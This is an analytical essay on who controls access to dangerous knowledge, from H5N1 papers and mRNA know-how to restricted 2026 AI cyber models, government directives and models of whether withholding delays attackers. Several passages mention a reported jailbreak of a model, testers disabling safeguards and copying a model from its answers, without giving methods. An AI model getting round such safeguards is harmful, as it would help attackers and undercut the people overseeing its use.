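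The H5N1 papers threatened this bargain within months. Fouchier's team had worked with a virus from Indonesia, so redaction could have denied the findings to a country that had supplied a sample. The advisory board's majority worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information and would stop cooperating.

### Could other manufacturers make mRNA vaccines safely?

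In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 products. The dispute soon centred on mRNA vaccines, which give cells temporary instructions to make a viral protein that the immune system learns to recognise. Drug companies argued that patents encourage research and that materials were scarce. They also cited safety. In May 2021, Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, wrote that inexperienced manufacturers would compete for raw materials and put everyone's safety at risk.

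Making vaccines is difficult. In early 2021, a contractor in Baltimore contaminated ingredients for about 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which does not use mRNA. The contractor was an experienced American company, so the accident is a reason for strict inspection but little reason to judge manufacturers by their country or by whether they compete with Pfizer. Regulators already inspect factories and refuse unsafe vaccines. The companies could also share their know-how when it suited them. Moderna taught Lonza, a Swiss contractor, to make the ingredient of its vaccine within months.

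WHO and its partners tested the claim more directly in 2021 by setting up a training and development centre in South Africa. Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, was to work out how to make an mRNA vaccine and teach manufacturers in other low- and middle-income countries. Moderna had promised not to enforce its patents during the pandemic but declined to help. Afrigen worked from published information and announced in February 2022 that it had made a vaccine at laboratory scale. It later taught its methods to partners in more than a dozen countries.

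Afrigen's work shows that a new manufacturer could learn the basic process without the original company, but not that Afrigen could safely supply millions of people. No vaccine from the programme reached the public during the emergency, and falling demand for COVID vaccines weakened the case for large trials. Better evidence comes from India, where regulators authorised an mRNA vaccine from the local company Gennova in June 2022 after trials with several thousand volunteers. Both examples support part of the companies' case, since learning took longer than the worst of the pandemic lasted, but one reason it took so long was the refusal to teach newcomers. The claim that others could not make the vaccines safely was strongest as a warning about how quickly new manufacturers could start in 2021, and much weaker as a reason to withhold know-how.

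The World Trade Organization agreed in June 2022 to make it easier for developing countries to override patents on COVID vaccines. The agreement did not require anyone to share know-how, which was what Afrigen lacked most.

### The unfinished bargain on samples and vaccines

WHO's members adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left its most difficult part for an annex on sharing dangerous microbes and the products that companies develop from them. Buder (2026) reports in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that the members missed their first deadline and in May 2026 gave themselves another year. Countries can't sign the agreement until the members finish the annex.

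African countries and the European Union have proposed competing systems, both with legally binding contracts and a laboratory network that WHO would coordinate. They disagree about where data should be kept and when a company's obligations should begin. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, rich countries want people to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. This would help researchers start quickly, but it would be hard to make companies share a vaccine if nobody knew which of them had used the sequence. Registration would be a fairly mild requirement as long as any qualified user could register without waiting for approval.

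The ninth round of talks on the WHO pandemic agreement ended on 13 November 2026. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reported "significant progress" but no final text, with three more rounds planned for early 2027 and a deadline in May. The new system may exclude influenza, which Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) notes is listed in the draft for further discussion.

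### Who had the least to gain from control?

| Case | Who judged the danger | What they wanted | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Molecular biologists | To resume their research | Funders and governments |
| H5N1 papers | A board of outside advisers | No direct stake, but NIH staffed the board | Officials, journals and authors |
| Smallpox stocks | The two holders, with advice from WHO | To keep their stocks | Nobody in practice |
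| mRNA know-how | Mainly the companies that had it | To protect sales and future products | Nobody could make them teach |

The H5N1 advisory board came closest to separating the assessment of danger from the interest in control. Its members did not own the research, sell a product based on it or gain exclusive use of what they advised others to withhold. They were also willing to change their advice in public. Asilomar comes second. The scientists there judged their own work, but they gained no lasting control over anyone else's and expected their rules to change. The smallpox arrangement has better inspections than either, but the holders of the virus can ignore a majority that wants it destroyed. The mRNA dispute had the least separation, because the companies that warned about unsafe competitors stood to lose business to them.

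The board would have been more convincing with staff from outside NIH and a few members from the countries where H5N1 was killing people. It also needed a trusted organisation to hold the withheld details and pass them to qualified researchers anywhere. WHO might have done this, but its members would first have had to agree on who qualifies. They have been arguing about a related question since 2007.

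## Which AI models have been held back, by whom, and who was let in?

The plan to share the bird flu details with selected scientists failed partly because no agency would choose the scientists. In 2026, AI companies began making similar choices about who could use their models, and within three months the US government was involved too.

### GPT-2 and release by size

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write false news stories, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abuse. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Nature's *Too dangerous to release* notes that even the full model could do very little by today's standards.

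When OpenAI released the full model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This is weak evidence about the full model, because the public had not yet had access to it, but somewhat better evidence about the August version. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the August version's text almost as credible as the full model's, at 6.7 out of 10 against 6.9. OpenAI also admitted that it could not know of every threat, and one group of outside researchers found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

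At each stage of GPT-2's release, everyone could download the same public version. A few research groups got larger versions early to study, but a small company or a foreign programmer did not need OpenAI's approval to use the public one. In 2026, companies gave their strongest models to some users and not to others, so it mattered much more who chose the users.

### Companies choose the defenders

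In April 2026, Anthropic picked the first users of Claude Mythos Preview, its model for finding software flaws. It wanted organisations whose systems make up a large part of what attackers could target, but it published no criteria for other companies to qualify. Open-source maintainers, the people who look after freely shared software, could apply through an existing programme. Anthropic also promised participants up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

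All eleven outside launch partners were American. Leicht describes start-ups, firms that install computer systems for others, and allied governments scrolling down the announcement for their names and finding only a few American corporations.

About a week later OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, only to vetted researchers and organisations. It followed this with GPT-5.5-Cyber and a security programme called Daybreak. It also restricted GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, to approved customers. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, had told Nature to expect Mythos to be "the first in a series rather than a one-off".

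These programmes gave the companies a good deal of influence over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Lobbying favours people who already know someone at the company, and a part-time maintainer who works alone is unlikely to have such contacts.

Anthropic explained its choices better when it added about 150 organisations on 2 June. It wrote that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The new members came from more than 15 countries, and many worked in sectors largely missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project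 Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU agency ENISA also got access.

Choosing organisations by the number of people at risk is sensible when only a few hundred can have the model, because one repair at a large supplier protects all its customers. But this method leaves out organisations that run their own unusual software, such as a local utility, and outsiders can't easily turn it into a rule they could apply, since Anthropic made the estimates itself.

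### An order without a licence

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on the same day that Anthropic expanded its programme. Under the order, the NSA would help develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and its director would then decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".

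The order directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got the model, and work with the government to select those partners. The order sets no limit on how long the public may have to wait after partners get access. It also states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

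The order also told officials to help provide security tools, including covered models where appropriate, to smaller operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Anthropic had prioritised larger organisations, whose software these operators depend on.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warned early on that the arrangement might become less voluntary in practice, because the review periods and the tier of trusted partners could become expectations that companies would feel bound to meet.

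### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but passes risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older, weaker model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

Three days later, the government sent Anthropic a letter barring every foreign national from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other AI companies to consider whether they now needed ways to check their users'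 nationality.

The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learnt of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The Stimson Center reports that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had alerted senior officials to one. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, Fable had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

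If that account is right, the marginal risk was very small. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government published no evidence that would let outsiders compare the two sides. But Anthropic had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who is also an executive at an AI security company, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). He can't speak for the whole industry, but he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research.

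The directive also suited the danger poorly. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, whom the letter left free to use Fable. The government's best defence is that foreign intelligence services and their hackers are among the most capable attackers, and that export controls were a legal tool it could use at once. That would explain a ban on some countries better than a ban on everyone without an American passport, including people in allied governments who were using the model for defence. (The administration was also running a programme to promote American AI abroad at the time, as Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) pointed out.)

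Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its own choice of partners in April had not been very transparent either. But a customer turned down by one company can still go to a competitor, whereas the directive took a product away from hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count.

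### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

Two weeks later the government took a different approach with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), dated 26 June, announced that the company was giving its new models only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. AsiaOne reported that there were roughly 20 partners and that OpenAI had not named any of them.

It is not entirely clear who picked the twenty partners, and no one published a rule for choosing them. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to confirm this when he wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", as TechCentral reported.

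OpenAI's two explanations for the limited release are hard to reconcile. In its post, OpenAI presented the phased release partly as a precaution, because testing cannot reveal every way people may use a model. But according to the Center for American Progress, Altman had written that the limited preview replaced an "open access launch" the company had been planning. OpenAI had also found that its strongest version, Sol, did not cross its own threshold for critical cyber danger. The government's request therefore seems to explain the restriction better than the company's own assessment.

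OpenAI cooperated but argued against the arrangement. It wrote that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, defenders and foreign partners. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public. The preview had lasted about two weeks, so most of those excluded probably lost little. The Center for American Progress was more concerned about the precedent of a company waiting for official approval before releasing a model.

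Also on 26 June, the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to some American defenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it was going to a small group of known organisations, while Fable was for anyone. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, though according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos for its foreign partners, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains.

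Critics objected more to how officials made these decisions than to the decisions themselves. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight." David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for the alarm. He said its chief executive had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks conceded that the warning was partly true.

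### The partner list and the meaning of "voluntary"

In July CNBC reported, citing unnamed people, that the administration was taking over the selection of users through a programme called Gold Eagle. Quartz (2026) relayed a report that companies would need Washington's approval before bringing partners into any model launch. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

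Officials finished the wider framework in early August and decided not to publish it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) added that it was unclear whether those partners could include foreign governments. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller AI laboratories were unhappy. They had reason to be, because they couldn't prepare to meet the framework's thresholds without knowing what they were.

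In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as one of the most sought-after in corporate America. Even people close to the process seemed unsure how it worked. One source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government's definition of a covered model amounted to telling companies they would know when they were making one.

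There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If the government published its cyber tests, a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and an attacker might learn which abilities worry officials most. But a list of partners, or the qualifications for becoming one, would reveal much less, and publishing the qualifications would have let a hospital or a foreign bank judge whether it was worth applying.

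The order is legally voluntary, since it creates no licence and no penalty for staying out, but companies have been under pressure to cooperate. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that in May, before the order, people at leading AI companies said they were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures. In June the government showed how harsh its measures could be, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted a restriction it openly disliked. In August, a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the system relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

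This doesn't prove that OpenAI was afraid of an order like Anthropic's. It may have valued a good relationship with the government for other reasons, or thought that a short preview was a small concession. But OpenAI had watched a competitor lose two products in one evening, so it could hardly treat a request from the same government as ordinary.

Stimson Center suspects a political motive. It notes that the June order came soon after a public clash over the military use of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and that officials can also use such tools to discipline companies that don't comply. The suspicion is reasonable, since the evidence behind the directive was secret and apparently thin. Officials also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without any such quarrel, which counts partly against the suspicion, but OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after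 launching. Whatever the motive, Stimson Center also fears that restricted access will put the benefits of AI "within the hands of a few government and industry actors".

### Published rules in the autumn

From August, the companies looked for ways to help more defenders without giving everyone the full model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explained that most of the danger comes from letting a user steer the model directly. The company therefore put Mythos 5 inside its own security product, which scans the customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers could use the model's findings without being able to ask it for an attack. This restricts them less than withholding the model entirely, but it helps only with the tasks the product's designers thought of.

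OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, first to selected organisations and then to paying customers. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Google was more restrictive with Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model. On 30 September it gave the model only to a limited group and withheld it from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

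On 6 October, Anthropic reorganised access around published requirements. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, all of which include its Mythos models.

| Tier | What members can do | Who may apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analyse malicious software, confirm and rank flaws, respond to attacks | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
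| Red Team Access | Write working attacks and test systems with the owner's permission | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Test critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

This was a large improvement on April. An applicant can now read what evidence Anthropic wants, such as a professional accreditation or a record of reported flaws, and which security measures it must have. A small testing firm without the usual credentials can qualify for the second tier if it has been registered for a year, describes its services publicly, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. The rules are closer to the registration system for telephones, where a manufacturer could learn the requirements in advance. But they are less predictable than that system, because meeting the listed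 requirements doesn't guarantee approval, and Anthropic both writes the rules and judges the applications.

The October rules also suggest that the government took over less completely than the July reports implied. Anthropic says that it reviews applications for the top tier with the US government, but it describes no government role in the other two. In August, Anthropic had also described Gold Eagle as an effort to coordinate the repair of software flaws, a much narrower job than approving every partner. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the order of 2 June called for both a clearinghouse for flaws and a say in choosing partners. The public evidence suggests that officials have most influence over the first users of a new model and the most dangerous uses, while companies decide most of the rest.

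In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find and exploit flaws, which it rated "Critical" for cyber danger. Some customers in Daybreak Red, the company's tier for authorised testing and attack-writing, have access, and OpenAI planned to extend it to all approved customers in that tier within weeks. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* names Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco as early users. OpenAI is also backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. That could help the rural hospitals mentioned in the order, provided they pass the vetting and have someone who can use such a tool.

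### How outsiders fared

The table shows who chose the users in the main cases and on what basis.

| Restriction | Who chose | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from April | Anthropic | Harm an attack on the user could cause |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, April | OpenAI | Vetting as a security researcher or organisation |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | US government | Nationality |
| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | OpenAI, reportedly with government approval of each customer | None published |
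| Early access under the August framework | Developers and the US government | Not public |
| Anthropic's three tiers, October | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Published evidence and security measures |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November | OpenAI | Approval for authorised security testing |

Foreign users had the least secure position. They were missing from the first list of named partners, gained a place in June and lost it ten days later over a dispute they had no part in. Their position has since improved. Anthropic's October rules accept a passport or national identity card as proof of identity, so being foreign doesn't exclude an applicant, although the company's terms still exclude Chinese and Russian firms. But a foreign hospital that comes to rely on one of these models has no assurance that Washington won't cut off foreign access again.

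Small firms did better once there were written rules. In April a start-up could only hope that Anthropic would notice it. Now it can apply, though preparing is harder for a small company than for a large one. For Red Team Access it must carry out background checks, control its employees' devices and restrict its network connections. These demands are reasonable for a tool that writes attacks, since a careless user could leak access to criminals. A more serious problem for some start-ups is that Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers question the model directly. A start-up can use Mythos to do security work for clients if Anthropic approves the service, but it cannot build a rival assistant on Mythos.

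Independent researchers who sell the flaws they find can now also apply for Defense Access. It helps them confirm a flaw but does not cover writing an attack that exploits it, which puts them at a disadvantage when a software company wants proof that the flaw is serious.

Open-source maintainers probably received the most attention outside the large companies. They could apply for Mythos Preview from the beginning, and in August Anthropic added $35 million in credits for organisations that help them. OpenAI says it sent maintainers 304 critical findings from GPT-6 Cyber with proposed repairs, but outsiders have not yet verified most of its results. Such help may be more useful to a volunteer than access to the model. By June, Anthropic was saying that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them, and a volunteer with a backlog of reports has little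 use for a tool that finds more. A drawback of the credits is that Anthropic decides which organisations get them.

Applicants whom Anthropic rejects may reapply to it after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, but its rules include no appeal to anyone else. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A company left off the government's list has even less recourse, because the June order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States in court. The company could not use the order to demand a place on the list or even a reason for its exclusion.

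## Does withholding an AI model delay the people it is meant to stop?

When a company gives a dangerous AI model only to approved users, it shuts out attackers and also many people who would have used it for defence. Both groups can look for a substitute. Whether the restriction makes anyone safer depends a good deal on who finds one first and what the approved defenders repair in the meantime.

### Compared with what?

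Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, the harm they add to what people could already do. In their six-step method, an analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. On their own, those six studies did not show that open models had made anything worse, though they were not necessarily wrong.

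Whether withholding a model delays misuse depends on what people could do without it. A model that accurately describes a dangerous virus adds little if Wikipedia has the same information. Closed models can also be misused, because people get round their safeguards. Kapoor and his colleagues found that open image models posed a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people. The models had made these images much easier to produce than Photoshop had, and victims had already suffered. They found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used other tools for this for years and there was no evidence that anyone had succeeded with an open model.

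The second verdict dates from February 2024, two years before Mythos. It also relied on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, which is much harder to defend now that models write working attacks. The verdict is therefore out of date, though the method is still useful. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't enough to determine whether a model should be released, because it leaves out the benefits of release and any danger nobody has thought of.

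### Would attackers get it anyway, and can defenders use it?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the same thing themselves or learnt it from each other, or if they can't understand or apply it. The attackers who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Defenders gain if a good fix exists and they can spread it easily.

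Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks, and many computers install the repair automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher explained how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and he knew of no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI research was probably less like software flaws than many AI researchers assumed, so openness would do less for security.

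A model that finds software flaws is a mixture of the two. Each flaw it finds is ordinary, and somebody can usually repair it. But releasing the model lets people search every program, including old ones that nobody maintains.

Researchers often defend publishing a result by saying that someone else will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, since otherwise everyone can use the same excuse. That is good advice for a profession that can act together, as biologists did in 1974, but it is less helpful to a single company whose foreign competitors will go ahead regardless.

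### Who waits longer?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a preprint, models some of these factors mathematically. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a withheld AI model, train their own on its answers, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a rival's release. Commey assumes that they find an adequate substitute at a rate λS, and that defenders outside the approved group find one at a rate λD. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so a rate of 2 a year means a wait of six months. In this mathematical model, the chance of finding a substitute in the coming week is the same however long someone has already waited.

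Under these assumptions, restriction gives skilled attackers an access advantage exactly when λS is greater than λD. Access here means expected time with the capability, with later years given less weight. There is some reason to expect λS to be greater, because a thief can ignore laws and terms of service that a hospital has to obey. But a defender who qualifies for access doesn't need a substitute. If Anthropic meets its two-day target for its lowest tier, λD would be very high for those who qualify.

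Commey's illustrative values are 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which imply average waits of about 13 and 17 months for a substitute. After a year of restriction, about 61% of the skilled attackers and 50% of the excluded defenders would have one. Releasing the model at the start would therefore have given 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders access to a capability they would otherwise still lack after that year. If the model is equally useful to both groups, defenders gain more from its release.

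This doesn't show that the company should release the model. The model may be much more useful for attack than for defence, and in one of Commey's examples attackers gain more from release even though they find substitutes four times as fast as defenders. Defenders may also find substitutes faster than attackers. If the defenders' rate is 1.5 and the attackers' is 0.2, release adds nearly four times as much for attackers after a year.

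The argument for releasing a model is stronger when a hostile state already has an equivalent one. Withholding the model then does not delay that state, but it may deprive defenders of a tool. Only other benefits, such as keeping the model from ordinary criminals, could justify withholding it.

Which substitutes count depends on who is deciding. A company acting alone has to count its competitors' releases, because it can't stop them. A government that can restrict all the companies in its territory should not count those companies' releases, or it will excuse each company because of the others' releases.

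### The odds of a useful head start

Suppose selected defenders get a model τ years before the public and complete repairs at a rate μ. This defender-first window protects people only if the defenders finish before it closes and before skilled attackers find a substitute for the model.

The chance that defenders finish in a short interval dt around time t is μ × e^(−μt) × dt. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that moment is e^(−λS × t). Multiplying the two and adding up the results from time 0 to τ gives the chance that the window works:

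μ/(μ+λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λS)τ))

The fraction at the front is the chance that defenders finish before attackers if the window never closes. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Commey's illustrative μ of 2.5 means that repairs take nearly five months on average. With a window of three months (0.25 years) and λS at 0.95, the fraction is 2.5/3.45, or 0.72, and the bracket is 0.58, so the chance is about 0.42. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 3 a year, the chance falls to about 0.34. The table adds longer windows and faster repairs.

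| Average repair time and length of window | Attackers never find a substitute | Attackers wait 13 months on average (λS = 0.95) | Attackers wait 4 months on average (λS = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months (μ = 2.5), three-month window | 46% | 42% | 34% |
| 4.8 months (μ = 2.5), one-year window | 92% | 70% | 45% |
| 2.4 months (μ = 5), three-month window | 71% | 65% | 54% |
| 2.4 months (μ = 5), one-year window | 99% | 84% | 62% |

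In the first row, the chance is below one half even if attackers never find a substitute, because most of the risk comes from slow repairs. Doubling the speed of repair would help more than stopping every attacker from finding a substitute. A longer window also helps, but much less when attackers are fast.

Nobody has measured these rates, so the percentages only illustrate how the formula combines them. The formula treats all the repairs as one job, though a browser may update itself overnight while a hospital scanner keeps the same flaw for years. It also assumes that the repairs work and that no approved user leaks the model.

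### How quickly do substitutes arrive?

Open-weight models are the easiest substitutes to study because anyone can download and test them. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general ability since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. Even four months may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and suggested that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although poor service from the companies that host open models may have exaggerated the gap on the private tests.

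General ability is only a rough guide to hacking ability, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open model at the time of testing was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, but AISI considers that weaker evidence because there were fewer tests.

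AISI warns against adding four to seven months to April 2026 and concluding that anyone could download a model as capable as Mythos Preview by November. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen, and a gap measured against older models doesn't predict when open models will make the same jump.

The next major open model, Kimi K3, supports the warning. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced it in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government evaluation, placed it significantly below the newest closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes two of the tests. The first used 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The leading American models turned 20 of them into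 attacks that took full control, while Kimi K3 turned none. But in the second test, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without active defenders in one of ten attempts. An expert would need about 20 hours for that attack.

The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's safeguards may explain part of the gap. An American official had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable 5. If Moonshot did so, those answers would have included little about hacking, because Fable's filters block advanced hacking requests. This explanation is speculative, but it fits Kimi K3's results, which are strong in general and weak in hacking. If it is right, restricting a model's answers also slows down anyone who tries to copy the model.

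Rival closed models arrived sooner than open ones. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to developers in April, the same month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By July, four publicly available closed models had completed the simulated network attack. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. But someone who got around those safeguards could have had much of this ability long before an open model offered it.

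If attackers waited four months on average, λS would be 3, the fast case in the table. These lags don't measure that wait directly, because attackers may steal a model earlier or need much longer to make use of a free one. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3. The mathematical model also assumes that attackers have a constant weekly chance of success, which poorly describes waiting for a release. If open weights were their only route and always took exactly four months, no attacker would have a substitute during a three-month window, and the window would have a 46% chance of working.

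### Finding the same flaws with other models

In AISLE's tests, free models recognised several of the published flaws that Mythos had found, but the tests used only code that AISLE had already picked out. Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan told Nolan that it is also hard to confirm that an attack on a flaw works. Anthropic claims that Mythos both searched for the flaws and confirmed the attacks by itself.

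Attackers might be able to find flaws in a large program with a small model by splitting the program into pieces and giving the model one piece at a time. A fair test of this method would have to include all the harmless pieces too, because if the model flagged most of them, someone would have to check thousands of false reports to find one real flaw.

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, thinks smaller models may achieve results comparable to Mythos's when used by someone with more technical skill, careful instructions and better tools. If so, Mythos adds much more to what a beginner can do than to what an expert can.

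### Deadlines and repairs

People who find software flaws have long faced a similar question about timing. They usually tell the maker first and the public later, so that the maker can prepare a fix. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled how long the maker should have before the public is told. In their model, the maker typically takes longer to release a fix than is best for society, because its customers bear part of the damage. A public body can therefore speed up the fix by setting an earlier disclosure date.

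Commey notes that his window has the same structure, but he treats the speed of repair as fixed. If deadlines affect that speed, a longer window may lead defenders to work more slowly, and extending it from three months to a year would help less than the table suggests. The comparison is also imperfect because disclosing a flaw exposes the customers of one maker, who has been warned, while releasing a model exposes everybody's software, including that of organisations that never had early access and so had no chance to use the time.

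The evidence on repairs during the restricted period is encouraging but incomplete. Judging by Mosk's figures on disclosures and repair times, firms with access to Mythos were repairing considerably more flaws than before. But firms often keep a flaw secret until they have a repair for it, so a large backlog of unrepaired flaws could build up without appearing in the disclosure figures. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had moved to checking and repairing, which suggests that there was such a backlog. The Stimson Center similarly argues that the people and systems that handle repairs often can't keep up with the reports they already receive.

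The number of flaws found is a poor substitute for the number repaired. OpenAI's 304 critical findings came with proposed repairs, but these protect nobody until maintainers check them and users install them. Commey points out that the White House gave no figures on repair times or harm prevented when it announced Gold Eagle, its programme for coordinating such work. The hashes that Anthropic published in April could help outsiders count repairs. Once the company reveals the flaws behind the hashes, outsiders can look up when each maker issued a repair, though they would still need to find out how many users had installed it.

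The American administration has also proposed cutting $700 million in 2027 from the agency that helps organisations protect their networks, according to the Stimson Center, which would make repairs harder. If slow repairs are the main weakness of a short window, this is a bad budget to cut.

### Attackers with little skill

Most people who might misuse a hacking model can't steal one or build their own. Commey calls them opportunistic attackers, and their rate of finding substitutes may be close to zero. In the earlier example, releasing the model after a year of restriction would give a new capability to 39% of the skilled attackers, 50% of the excluded defenders, and nearly all of the unskilled attackers. Each unskilled attacker may do less damage than an intelligence agency, but there could be a great many of them. Hindering them can justify a restriction even if it delays skilled attackers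 less than defenders.

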